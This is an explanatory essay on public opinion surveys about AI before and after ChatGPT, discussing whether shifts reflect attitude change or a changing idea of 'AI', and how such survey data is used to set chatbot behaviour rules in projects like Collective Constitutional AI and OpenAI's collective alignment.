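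Participants considered seven decisions: identifying fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing a job applicant for an interview, ending a course of therapy and releasing a prisoner. For each, they rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to decide. They also chose the best of four arrangements, ranging from AI alone to humans alone.

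On average across the seven decisions, "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30% of answers, while "definitely acceptable" fell from 13% to 10%. The share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18% to 26%, and the share who wanted AI to decide under human supervision fell from 30% to 26%. Support for human decisions with advice from AI hardly changed.

Acceptance fell moderately, from an average of about 2.8 to 2.6 when answers are scored from 1 to 5 and "don't know" is left out. The combined share of the two unfavourable answers rose from 47% to 52%. The strongest unfavourable answer alone rose by slightly more than that, so some of the change may have come from people who already disliked the idea and now disliked it more.

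Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven scenarios according to the caption of the paper's main chart, but in five according to the results section. The demand for human control rose significantly in five scenarios.

### Did the Swiss primer hold the object still?

Participants first read a primer defining AI as software that learns from data and can then make decisions or predictions. Its examples were digital assistants such as Alexa and Siri, self-driving cars, personal recommendations such as Amazon's, and systems that control robots, moderate social media or recognise faces. The primer limited the term to systems "in use today and their obvious further developments" and excluded "unrealistic" machines that surpass human intelligence, such as Skynet from the Terminator films and HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

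This is a much tighter definition than most polls give, and it should have kept some people from judging film robots. But the systems in use changed between the surveys, so even participants who followed the instructions exactly would have judged a different set in July 2023 than in January 2022. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and by the second, 96% of the participants had heard of it and 45% had tried it.

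The scenarios narrowed the question further by specifying a decision, but they left the kind of AI system open. An AI system that diagnoses patients could be a program trained on thousands of scans or a chatbot given a patient's file. A person who has seen ChatGPT confidently state something false might accept the scan-reading program and reject the chatbot, and might have made the same distinction in 2022 if asked.

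The researchers share some of this doubt. They say they can't be certain that the primer gave all participants an equivalent idea of AI, and that the fall in acceptance may partly reflect "evolving conceptions of what constitutes 'AI'". They also worry that the word "unrealistic" may have discouraged people from voicing fears about more advanced machines. Any such effect may have weakened between the surveys, since the line between realistic and unrealistic machines was harder to draw in 2023.

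Outright rejection rose in all seven scenarios, including uses that people accepted fairly readily, such as detecting fake news. This would happen if people had lost goodwill toward AI in general, but it would also happen if they had started picturing a machine they trusted less.

The differences between groups are suggestive at most. People with university degrees kept roughly the same views, while those with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly in five scenarios, and men's only in the loan decision. This comparison can exaggerate the gender difference, because a fall that just misses statistical significance may be nearly as large as one that just reaches it. The researchers suggest that education and gender may affect the accounts of AI that people come across. If so, some groups' idea of AI may also have changed more than others'.

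The 2023 survey asked about experience with ChatGPT, but the researchers left this out of their main regression. Comparing regular users with people who had never tried ChatGPT could have shown whether acceptance was lowest among those most likely to have had a chatbot in mind. Because people choose whether to use a chatbot, the comparison would not have separated a change in attitudes from a change in what respondents pictured as AI.

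### Defining a machine by what it can do

The meaning of "in use today" changes with every new product, so a definition based on ability should be steadier. In *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, Jason Jones and Steven Skiena of Stony Brook University asked about a computer system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). They surveyed nearly 500 Americans in March 2021 and a separate group of about the same size in April 2023.

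In 2023 people believed more strongly than in the earlier year that AGI is possible, and were more firmly against giving it the same rights as a human being. *What does the American public really think of AI?* (2024), a summary from the university, reports no significant change in attitudes to building AGI, which people weakly favoured in both years.

If respondents kept to the definition, ChatGPT seems to have changed what they thought possible more than what they wanted. That would be useful to know, because the two are easy to confuse in a single question about concern. However, a shift of a few points in support for building AGI could have gone undetected in samples of this size.

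Even with a fixed definition, respondents may have pictured different things in different years. Someone asked about a machine with every human ability might have imagined an android in 2021 and a much better ChatGPT in 2023. An android with a face is easier to think of as a being with rights than a program that answers questions, so the firmer opposition to rights could be partly due to a change in what respondents pictured.

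The sample changed more clearly than the definition did. Google closed the survey service that Jones and Skiena used in 2021, and they moved to Prolific, whose members may be more confident about what computers can do than the web users Google reached. That could explain some of the greater belief in AGI, though it is a weaker explanation for the fall in support for rights.

### Robots, AIs and digital minds

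The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey changed less between rounds. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,232 US adults who took it in November and December 2021, and 1,169 others who took it in April and May 2023. Both rounds used the same recruitment method and nearly all the same questions. Every page that used the term "robots/AIs" defined it as anything intelligent that people build, now or in the future, with or without a body. The definition gave robots, digital copies of brains and problem-solving software as examples.

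That definition is constant, but it includes almost everything the word "AI" can bring to mind. Anthis and colleagues deliberately avoided naming products that might soon go out of date, and they regard differences in how people interpret the terms as part of the public opinion they want to track. This is reasonable for a survey meant to run for many years, but it means that a change in the results could reflect a change in people's attitudes or in what they picture as AI.

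People felt more threatened in 2023. The share who agreed that robots/AIs may be harmful to them personally rose from 51% to 59%. The share rose from 65% to 70% for harm to people in the US, and from 69% to 75% for harm to future generations. People also attributed more mental capacity to AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating for thinking analytically rose from 62.7 to 67.1, and the average rating for having feelings rose from 33.7 to 36.5.

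The share who thought that some existing AI is sentient, 19% in 2023, did not change significantly, and neither did support for policies to protect sentient AI. Support for banning sentient AI rose from 58% to 62%, but the rise was not quite significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. People also expected sentient AI sooner, but that was the only question with new wording, and Anthis and colleagues advise caution about the result.

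A third AIMS survey, of 1,099 people between May and July 2023, allows a rough check of one version of object change. It asked the same questions about the minds of large language models, which scored 57.7 for analytical thinking and 31.9 for feelings, lower than "robots/AIs" had scored in either year. If people had merely switched from picturing robots to picturing language models, their ratings of AI's mental abilities should have fallen. They rose, so something else must have changed. The check is rough because the third survey described language models as algorithms trained on massive datasets, and this dry description may have lowered the scores.

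In AIMS, participants also rated how much moral concern they should show for each of eleven specific kinds of AI, such as human-like companion robots, factory robots and complex language algorithms. Ratings rose significantly for all of them except video game characters. This is better evidence of attitude change than any answer about "AI" in general, because a factory robot was much the same thing in 2021 and 2023.

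None of the survey's general statements about moral concern, such as that torturing sentient robots/AIs is wrong, showed a significant change. This looks like a real example of the invented case above, in which support changed for every kind of AI but the overall figure stayed the same. In 2023 people showed more concern for human-like companion robots (3.3 out of 5) than for language algorithms (2.9), so a shift from picturing the robots to picturing the algorithms would have hidden some of the rise. But the general statements were mostly about sentient AI and used a different scale, which may simply have been less sensitive.

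### General and specific questions to officials

ChatGPT's release also fell between two surveys of local elected officials in the US. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, put identical questions to 524 officials in spring 2022 and to a separate sample of 504 a year later. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The second sample had slightly more Republicans, who favour regulation less, so a change in party make-up can't explain the overall rise.

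The officials' support for the fifteen policies they considered did not change significantly. These policies included stricter data privacy rules, retraining for people who lose their jobs, and regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. The main analysis also found no significant change in how the officials expected AI to affect jobs, mental health, surveillance or democracy.

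A change in what officials pictured as AI could produce this contrast. Officials asked about regulating "AI" decide for themselves what the term covers, and in 2023 many may have thought of a chatbot that hadn't existed a year earlier. Data privacy rules and retraining schemes mean much the same whatever kind of AI an official pictures, so answers about them should be steadier. On this reading, officials kept their views on particular policies but now thought of something that seemed to need more regulation.

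There are at least two other explanations. People may decide that the government should act before they decide what it should do. The questions about specific policies could also easily have missed a modest rise in support, because each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, leaving about 170 answers per policy in each year.

Expectations were also less stable than the main analysis suggests. In 2022, 37% of officials expected AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. In 2023, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. The main analysis counted officials as neutral if they did not know what effect AI would have. When Hatz and colleagues instead estimated what those officials would have answered, expectations of several benefits, taken together, were significantly lower in 2023. The officials seem to have become gloomier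 about AI, which makes attitude change at least part of the explanation for their support for regulation.

### Pew's series

Pew has asked its question on concern and excitement six times, which makes it more useful than any pair of surveys. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited, by age, and the percentage who had heard or read a lot about AI. The age figures come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

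| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Heard a lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | No figure |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 26 |
| August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 33 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 40 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 47 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 48 (February) |

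Pew has kept the wording of the concern question the same since December 2022 and has drawn every sample from the same panel. The 2021 version asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and came after Pew's old introductory sentence about AI recognising speech and pictures. Concern was almost the same in 2021 and 2022, so the new wording probably made little difference, unless it cancelled out a real change.

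Almost all of the overall rise took place between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023. To see whether a change in what people pictured could have caused it, suppose that 40% of Americans switched from an older image of AI to chatbots in those months, and that nobody's view of either changed. For overall concern to rise by 14 points, concern would have to be 35 points higher among people picturing chatbots than among people picturing the older image.

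Few differences between kinds of AI seem to be that large. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 US adults in October 2025 about AI, with self-driving cars, face recognition and recommendations as examples, and then separately about generative AI. 49% gave AI one of the top two ratings for risk to society, compared with 40% for generative AI. If that gap had applied in 2023, switching from AI to generative AI would have lowered the perceived risk. Some of the gap could be due to the rating labels, since the top two in the printed results are "mostly" and "very" risky for AI but "very" and "extremely" risky for generative AI. Many respondents may also have had chatbots in mind for both questions. Even so, a difference of 35 points in the other direction looks unlikely.

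This simple change in what people pictured therefore probably explains only a small part of the rise. It is harder to rule out a more radical change, in which ChatGPT led people to stop thinking about present products altogether and consider what such machines might become. Someone who judged a voice assistant in 2022 and a future superhuman machine in 2023 could easily have gone from excitement to concern.

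The stable overall figure since 2023 also masks opposite changes in two age groups. From August 2023 to June 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults were already the most likely to think of text generation tools in YouGov's 2023 poll, so a first encounter with chatbots is a weak explanation for their later rise in concern. Their expectations about work are a better explanation, since the share who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the US rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But that question didn't define "AI" either, and the systems available to employers changed a great deal in those two years.

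### Signs of a changing object

One of Pew Research Center's factual questions gives a clearer hint that the object changed. In December 2022, 28% of US adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a day. The share fell to 22% in February 2024 and has since risen to 36%. Americans are unlikely to have had less contact with AI after a year in which companies were adding it to many products. A more plausible reason for the drop is that many people had come to think of AI mainly as chatbots, which they did not yet use much, and had stopped counting maps, film suggestions and voice assistants. Other questions in the 2022 survey might also have reminded respondents of these everyday uses.

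Morning Consult (2023) found that adults' perceived daily interactions with AI were largely unchanged between 2021 and 2023, despite many new applications. Their self-reported knowledge of AI had not grown either, with 47% in both years saying they had heard of AI and knew a little about it. Pew's respondents, by contrast, increasingly said they had heard a lot. These results are compatible, since a person can hear much more about AI without feeling better informed. People may also have raised their standard for knowing about AI as they discovered how much there was to know, which would be beta change.

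Concern and awareness rose together only briefly. The share who had heard a lot about AI grew by 14 points between August 2023 and June 2025, while concern fell slightly. This suggests that hearing more about AI is not enough to make people worried. What people heard in the first half of 2023 may have been more alarming, or the people who were easily worried by the news may already have been worried by that summer.

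In 2026 Pew dropped the introductory sentence from its awareness question, which broke the series, and Gottfried and colleagues mark the new figure to warn readers. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 47% to 48%. The old sentence may have made some people think of dictation software and photo albums, about which they had heard little. Without it, they may have thought of ChatGPT. The small rise could therefore reflect a continuing but slower trend, or the change in wording. Pew could have measured the effect of the wording and corrected the series if it had kept the sentence for a random half of the sample.

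The concern question may have a hidden break in the same place. From 2022 to 2025, Pew asked it in the same surveys as the awareness question, so many respondents had probably just read the sentence about speech and pictures. If the June 2026 survey did not include that sentence, its respondents were freer to choose what to judge. Overall concern rose only 2 points from 2025 to 2026, so any effect on the total is probably small.

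Surveys from the University of Wisconsin–Madison show how changing the primer can make results hard to compare. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020) defined AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, and gave no examples. By 2025 the university had added self-driving cars and film recommendations as examples, along with a statement that some AI can replace humans for many tasks. It had also changed survey firms. Support for research on AI rose from 53% in the earlier survey to 61% in the later one, but because the primer and the firm had both changed, there is no way to tell how much of the rise reflects a change in public attitudes.

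### Why two surveys cannot isolate ChatGPT

Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* (2023) reported the results of the AIMS surveys. The title is accurate if "since" refers only to time, but most readers will take it to mean that ChatGPT caused the increased alarm, which two surveys can't establish.

Two surveys can't show when a change happened between them. About a year passed between the first AIMS survey and ChatGPT's release, and fear of AI could have been rising throughout. The Swiss study has a similar gap of about ten months. Pew's December 2022 survey found almost no change in general concern in the US from the year before, which makes an earlier rise less likely there and narrows the period of the rise from 21 months to less than eight.

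In those eight months alone, OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft and Google introduced their own chatbots, and prominent researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. The longer AIMS interval also includes June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly argued that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. That episode seems more relevant than ChatGPT to questions about whether AI has feelings.

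The effect of news coverage is especially hard to separate from the effect of ChatGPT itself. In Switzerland, AI's share of the news roughly tripled, and the researchers suggest that reports of errors and bias in language models contributed to the fall in acceptance. Much of this coverage existed only because of ChatGPT, so it is partly a way ChatGPT affected opinion rather than a separate explanation. But a better chatbot might reassure people who grew worried because they found one unreliable, and might not reassure those who worried because of what they had read about job losses or extinction.

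Researchers usually isolate the effect of an event by comparing people it reached with people it didn't. This is hard to do for ChatGPT because only 4% of the Swiss participants in 2023 had never heard of it, and they presumably differed from everyone else in other ways. A partial substitute is to ask about another technology, such as gene editing, in the same surveys. If concern about both had risen equally, a general loss of trust in technology would explain the rise better than anything specific to AI. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences on officials' support for regulation.

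### What a panel could add

The comparisons above are between different groups of people, so they can't show how any one person's view changed. A panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly, could show this, but it could distinguish a change in attitude from a change in what people picture as AI only if it also recorded what they pictured each time.

Each interview would need three parts. Respondents would first answer the usual question about AI, with no definition. They would then say what they had pictured. Finally, they would rate several named systems, such as factory robots, film recommendations and chatbots, regardless of what they had pictured.

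Suppose Farah, an invented respondent, pictures a robot in the first interview and rates AI 2 out of 5. She also rates chatbots 4. A year later she pictures a chatbot and rates AI 3. An ordinary panel would record that she has become more favourable, but her opinion of chatbots has fallen from 4 to 3. Her answer about AI rose by 1 because the change of referent added 2 points and the change of attitude took 1 away. In symbols, when a person switches from an old referent to a new one,

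later rating of new − earlier rating of old = (later rating of new − earlier rating of new) + (earlier rating of new − earlier rating of old).

The first bracket is attitude change and the second is object change. The second bracket is zero for anyone who keeps the same referent. Because the calculation follows individuals, newcomers who had always been less favorable toward chatbots would not be counted as people who had changed their minds.

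Such a panel would also have problems. Participants who have to say which AI they mean may remember their answer and repeat it the next year, so a fresh sample should answer the same questions each time as a check. Some participants will drop out, and those bored by the subject may leave first. A panel also cannot measure attitudes toward something before it exists. In early 2022 a researcher could have asked about chatbots, but respondents would have thought of the clumsy programs on customer service pages.

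A cheaper design would repeat the open question about first associations in every survey and report attitudes separately for each answer. Pew first asked that question in 2026, and Cheng and colleagues collected metaphors every month from May 2023, so no comparable record exists from before ChatGPT. Pollsters can no longer measure what people had in mind in 2021, but if they start recording it now, they will be able to interpret the next sudden change in results.

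## Opinion data as a guide to how AI systems should behave

AI companies have begun to collect public opinion to help them choose an alignment target, meaning the values, preferences or rules that a system is meant to follow. Misjudging what respondents had in mind may lead a pollster to publish a misleading headline, and may lead a company to train a chatbot on rules that people wrote while picturing a different machine.

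### Three kinds of opinion data

Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, published general opinions about AI from 51,993 Americans whom YouGov surveyed in November and December 2025. Of these, 64% were worried that AI would displace jobs, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, and 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about it. Anthropic can learn a good deal about its public standing from these figures, but almost nothing about how Claude should answer a question about vaccines.

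System preferences are about how a particular system should act, such as whether a chatbot should give its own opinion on abortion. Because the question names the system, there are fewer things respondents might picture, though they may still have different ideas of what a chatbot can do.

People also have moral and political views unrelated to AI. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to describe their values, including the qualities they look for in friends. Respondents often mentioned honesty, hard work and empathy. Their ideas about AI can't distort these answers, because the question doesn't mention it. But developers run into difficulty when they apply the answers to a machine. Honesty applies to a chatbot fairly well, but hard work means little for software that doesn't get tired, and some people who value empathy in a friend may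 find it false in a program.

A change in what people picture as AI is therefore the biggest problem for general opinions about AI, which can change without anyone changing their mind about any system. It is a smaller problem for preferences about systems, and it affects moral views only if someone applies them to AI.

### From survey results to an alignment target

Dreksler and colleagues include guidance on model behaviour among the uses of opinion research, though they add that surveys have distinct limits as a way for people to take part in decisions. The argument for using surveys in this way can be set out in four steps:

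1. AI systems should answer to the preferences of the public.
2. Surveys reveal those preferences.
3. The thing that respondents judged is the thing that developers are aligning.
4. Survey results should therefore shape the alignment target.

In support of the first premise, the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that public input is crucial if generative AI will shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale. But a majority could impose its rules on everyone else. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a constitution written by the public involves a kind of majority rule. The public may also want things that harm people who never use the system.

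Someone has to choose the rules for how AI systems behave, and without public input a small group of developers will do it. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) surveyed both AI practitioners and the general public because the people who build AI may not have the same priorities as those who live with it. Opinion data can reasonably guide those rules if public preferences count alongside rights and safety rather than override them.

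One objection to the second premise is that many people have no settled preferences about AI until someone asks. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants first rated how important it was that a language model be factual, well written, creative and so on. They then chatted with several models and rated how well their favourite did on each of these qualities and how much each had influenced their choice. These later ratings correlated only weakly with the initial ones.

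That result is weaker evidence against surveys than it seems, because a person who cares a lot about accuracy won't necessarily receive an accurate reply. It is fairer to compare the importance ratings with the reasons people gave for their choices, but almost everyone had rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness as very important, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100. When people hardly differ on a question, their answers are unlikely to correlate strongly with anything else. Kirk and colleagues also mention features of the conversations, the models and the task that could have weakened the link. Surveys provide evidence of people's preferences, but a single answer is weak evidence.

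The third premise fails whenever respondents picture something other than the system that developers are training. The usual remedy is to name the system in the survey. This helps, as primers and named uses do, but a rule can still be ambiguous in other ways.

### One rule for three machines

A survey statement such as "AI should always defer to a human" will sound like common sense to many people, but what they are agreeing to depends on what they picture.

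| Referent | Who the human might be | What deferring would mean | A reason to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | The worker beside it | Stopping as soon as the worker says so | A sudden stop could drop a heavy load |
| Video feed | The viewer, a parent or the company's staff | Showing what that person wants shown | A viewer may ask for videos that harm her |
| Chatbot | The user or the developer | Doing what that person asks, and perhaps accepting his opinions | A user may want help with fraud or be wrong about a fact |

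Suppose 60% of respondents picture the robot, and 95% of them agree; 10% picture the video feed, and 50% of them agree; and 30% picture the chatbot, and 40% of them agree. Overall, 74% agree. A company that makes chatbots might conclude that three-quarters of the public want an obedient chatbot, even though most respondents who pictured one rejected the idea.

Replacing "AI" with "a chatbot" would remove this error, but it wouldn't specify which human the chatbot should defer to. If a user asks for instructions that the developer has forbidden, the chatbot can't obey both. The question needs to name the machine, the person and preferably the decision. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* named the decisions, asking Swiss respondents how much control humans should have over seven of them.

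### The public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models with a constitution, a list of principles that a language model uses to choose the better of two replies. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes replacing the company's list with one from the public.

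The participants were 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. Their instructions, headed "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!", named ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard as examples and explained that such a system can provide information, write essays and computer code, and help with research. Participants voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own for others to vote on.

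Huang and colleagues told participants what they were judging much more clearly than most polls do, but their method depended on leaving some people out. To take part, people had to say they had discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with family or friends in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Pilot studies without this filter had attracted too many useless submissions. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of a product never talk about it, so the filter was probably much stricter than that figure suggests. It would have removed many of the people whose idea of AI was least influenced by chatbots.

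Even so, some of the statements seem to be about machines other than chatbots. Participants wrote that AI should not rule humans, aspire to lead them, or wish to eradicate them. One principle in the final constitution, that the model should not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction, closely follows the first law of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. Participants may still have been thinking of fictional robots, even though they had just read about Claude and Bard.

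There are more charitable explanations. The researchers had started the vote with 21 statements of their own, including one that the AI shouldn't threaten humanity, so participants may have been following their lead. Huang and colleagues doubt that these affected the outcome much, since the final pool contained 275 statements. Asimov's rule also makes sense for a chatbot, which could do harm by ignoring a user who mentions suicide. The researchers labelled another of their own statements, "The AI should be obedient to the user", as both specific to language models and related to existential risk, so even they had more than one concern in mind.

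The researchers dealt with some mismatches by deleting statements, such as one saying that the AI should report illegal activity, which the chatbot had no means of doing. They then rewrote the chosen statements as instructions for comparing replies, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This loses little for respect, but the wish that AI should never rule humans became an instruction to choose the reply "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". No single reply can rule anyone, so the model may have learned only to sound less bossy, and the training could hardly address any fears participants had about powerful machines.

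To choose the statements, Huang and colleagues sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. They then calculated a score for each statement:

*G* = *P*(agree in group A) × *P*(agree in group B).

The lowest-scoring statement included in the constitution scored about 0.72. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about 83% of all participants would support it, but it would score only 0.57 and be left out. The scoring method therefore partly addresses the worry about majority rule. It does not protect a small minority scattered across both groups, because a statement that a tenth of each group strongly opposes can still score 0.81.

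The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, using the public's for one and Anthropic's for the other. About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

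The public model's answers to political survey questions were also slightly less like those of Americans, by 2 to 3 points for every group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. If so, the result shows why people's moral and political views are a poor guide to what they want from a machine. The public had asked for impartiality, and a developer who copied the public's opinions into a chatbot would have made it more opinionated.

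Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. They also say that choosing, merging and rewording statements could each make the final list a less valid measure of public preferences.

### What people mean by "truthful"

In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues collected preferences about language models from people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the UK and the US. Participants read a short primer on language models and wrote instructions for how one should behave. They then had 8,011 conversations with 21 models, on topics they chose, and rated the replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The project produced a dataset for other researchers and did not retrain a model.

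There is little doubt about what people are judging when they rate a reply on their screen. Their written instructions are harder to interpret, even though everyone was told that the subject was an AI language model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the 1,500 instructions by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49% of the instructions, while most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter. But some people who wanted truthfulness asked for claims with sources, some for the opinions of experts, and some for unpopular views. A chatbot that always sided with the experts would satisfy one group and annoy another.

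So even when a sentence names the machine, the rest of it can still be ambiguous. Researchers also can't always tell what people meant. When two of them independently sorted a tenth of the answers, their agreement was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the 49% figure for truthfulness is only approximate. The answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale regard them as "top of mind" preferences that recent news may have influenced.

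Many participants also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do when a user asks. Someone may want a chatbot to be formal at work and playful in a story. A survey question about whether chatbots should be formal would force that person to pick one.

### Ranking replies at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge specific replies rather than abstract rules. Each person saw 5 to 20 requests a user might make, each with four possible replies. They ranked the replies, explained their choices and scored criteria for a good answer. OpenAI wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave.

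Since participants never read the Model Spec, OpenAI had a language model rank the same replies according to it. People agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some of the agreement may have arisen because OpenAI had previously trained the ranker on data related to human preferences. The ranker may also have applied the Model Spec in ways its authors did not intend.

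Researchers and automated systems then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some for the next version of the Model Spec, put off others, and rejected some as wrong in principle or impractical. The adopted proposals changed the written rules but did not immediately change a model.

Inferring rules from how people ranked replies brings back some of the uncertainty that the rankings had removed. People who prefer a reply that gives both sides of an argument about taxes may want balance on all political questions, or on taxes but not on vaccines, or they may just have liked how that reply was written. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with participants. It also says that people judged each reply without weighing one principle against another, so someone could approve of erotic content without considering children's safety.

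A later study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used criteria that participants had rated and written to find out why they preferred some replies to others. The cleaned data contain about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to explain the Islamic context. Both criteria concern the same reply to the same question, so they seem to reflect a real disagreement rather than confusion about what "AI" means.

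To test the criteria, the researchers asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones to rank fresh replies. Individuals preferred the reply that better met the criteria in a little over 60% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time, so they predict a crowd's preferences better than one person's. Hitzig and colleagues present them as a way to compare models and study disagreement, not as a description of what everyone wants.

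Other researchers have focused on who judges a model's replies. Most developers train chatbots partly by having people compare replies and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing the usual pools of raters with panels drawn by lot to match the population. This should make the judgments more representative, but panel members can misunderstand a question just as easily as the usual raters.

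### Agents that speak for people

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) use language model agents to represent people in discussions. Each agent interviews one person, then argues for that person's views in a group of agents while another program drafts a policy. A busy person could in principle contribute to hundreds of decisions this way.

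The researchers first tested the method by having a language model play 368 invented Americans, each with a life story. In 1,000 discussions, agents representing these characters wrote rules for swarms of AI agents that work together with little human direction. Of the final policies, 916 required humans to approve some kind of action. No member of the public took part, so this result does not measure public support for AI deferring to humans, although it resembles strong support.

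All of these discussions ended at the earliest point allowed because the agents already agreed. Language models may be too agreeable, or general rules may be easy to accept because each side can read its own meaning into them, as people may do when they agree that AI needs careful management. To get disagreement, Anthis and colleagues made the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities on topics such as AI and privacy.

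They measured an agent's influence by comparing the budget its character had wanted with the group's final budget:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets).

If a character wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the differences add up to 20 and the similarity is 90. In one experiment, similarity averaged 75.0 for a character's own group and 68.8 for groups it had no part in, so having a representative raised similarity by about 6 points. Agents had more influence when their characters told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative.

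Such agents can misrepresent people because the word "AI" is ambiguous. One of the priorities for the economy was that labour laws should protect human work from being done by AI. Suppose a woman supports this because she is thinking of warehouse robots. Her agent receives only her words. The researchers' instructions tell it to ask two follow-up questions about her opinions, but don't tell it to find out which kind of AI she means. If another agent then argues that chatbots help office workers, hers may defend a ban on chatbots that she never wanted.

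The problem is easier to miss when the participants are simulated. Each character's picture of AI comes entirely from the language model, which may give all 368 characters much the same one. Their answers would then look consistent even though real people understood the question in different ways.

The researchers also recruited 746 real Americans. Each tried three methods: joining a discussion with AI agents, having an agent as a representative, and giving an interview to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining in, 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single system. Only these human participants answered general questions about AI, such as whether they agreed that "I can trust AI" and "AI is reliable". The questions did not define AI. Many participants probably had chatbots in mind after dealing with them for an hour or so.

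People with more positive attitudes to AI were more satisfied with all three methods. A general liking for AI may have made people enjoy the study, or people who had just enjoyed the study may have answered the general questions with its agents in mind. The general questions did not determine the budgets, so their ambiguity affects the policies themselves less than it affects the explanation of who likes these methods.

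A better way to investigate this is to compare people's answers about "your agent" with their answers about "AI agents", since the questionnaire asks the same questions about both, such as whether each is capable of being rational. The comparison would show how far people extend their judgment of one system to the whole category. It would also help if each agent simply asked in the interview what kind of AI its person is picturing and repeated the answer to the group.

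### What the remedies cost

Asking people to rate actual replies is the most direct way to remove doubt about what they are picturing, but it has the same weaknesses as asking about named uses. The results depend on which requests the researchers choose, and they go out of date quickly. A person rating one reply is also unlikely to think about what happens when a chatbot gives similar replies to millions of people. OpenAI gives the example of large-scale political persuasion, which its reviewers considered separately because participants had judged single conversations.

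Deliberation deals better with effects on society. Organisers give a group information and time to discuss it, often with a neutral moderator, then ask for their views. By then, participants should have clearer and more similar ideas of what they are judging. Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching and more time for discussion in communities that have had little contact with generative AI.

However, people who have been through this process no longer represent the public. Suppose a random sample of 1,000 adults spends a weekend learning how chatbots work. Their answers beforehand show roughly what the country thinks, while their answers afterward show what it might think if everyone had spent the weekend the same way. The later answers may be a better basis for a rule, just as a jury's verdict is better after the trial than before it. But a company that adopts the rule can't say that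 its users want it, and many of them may not.

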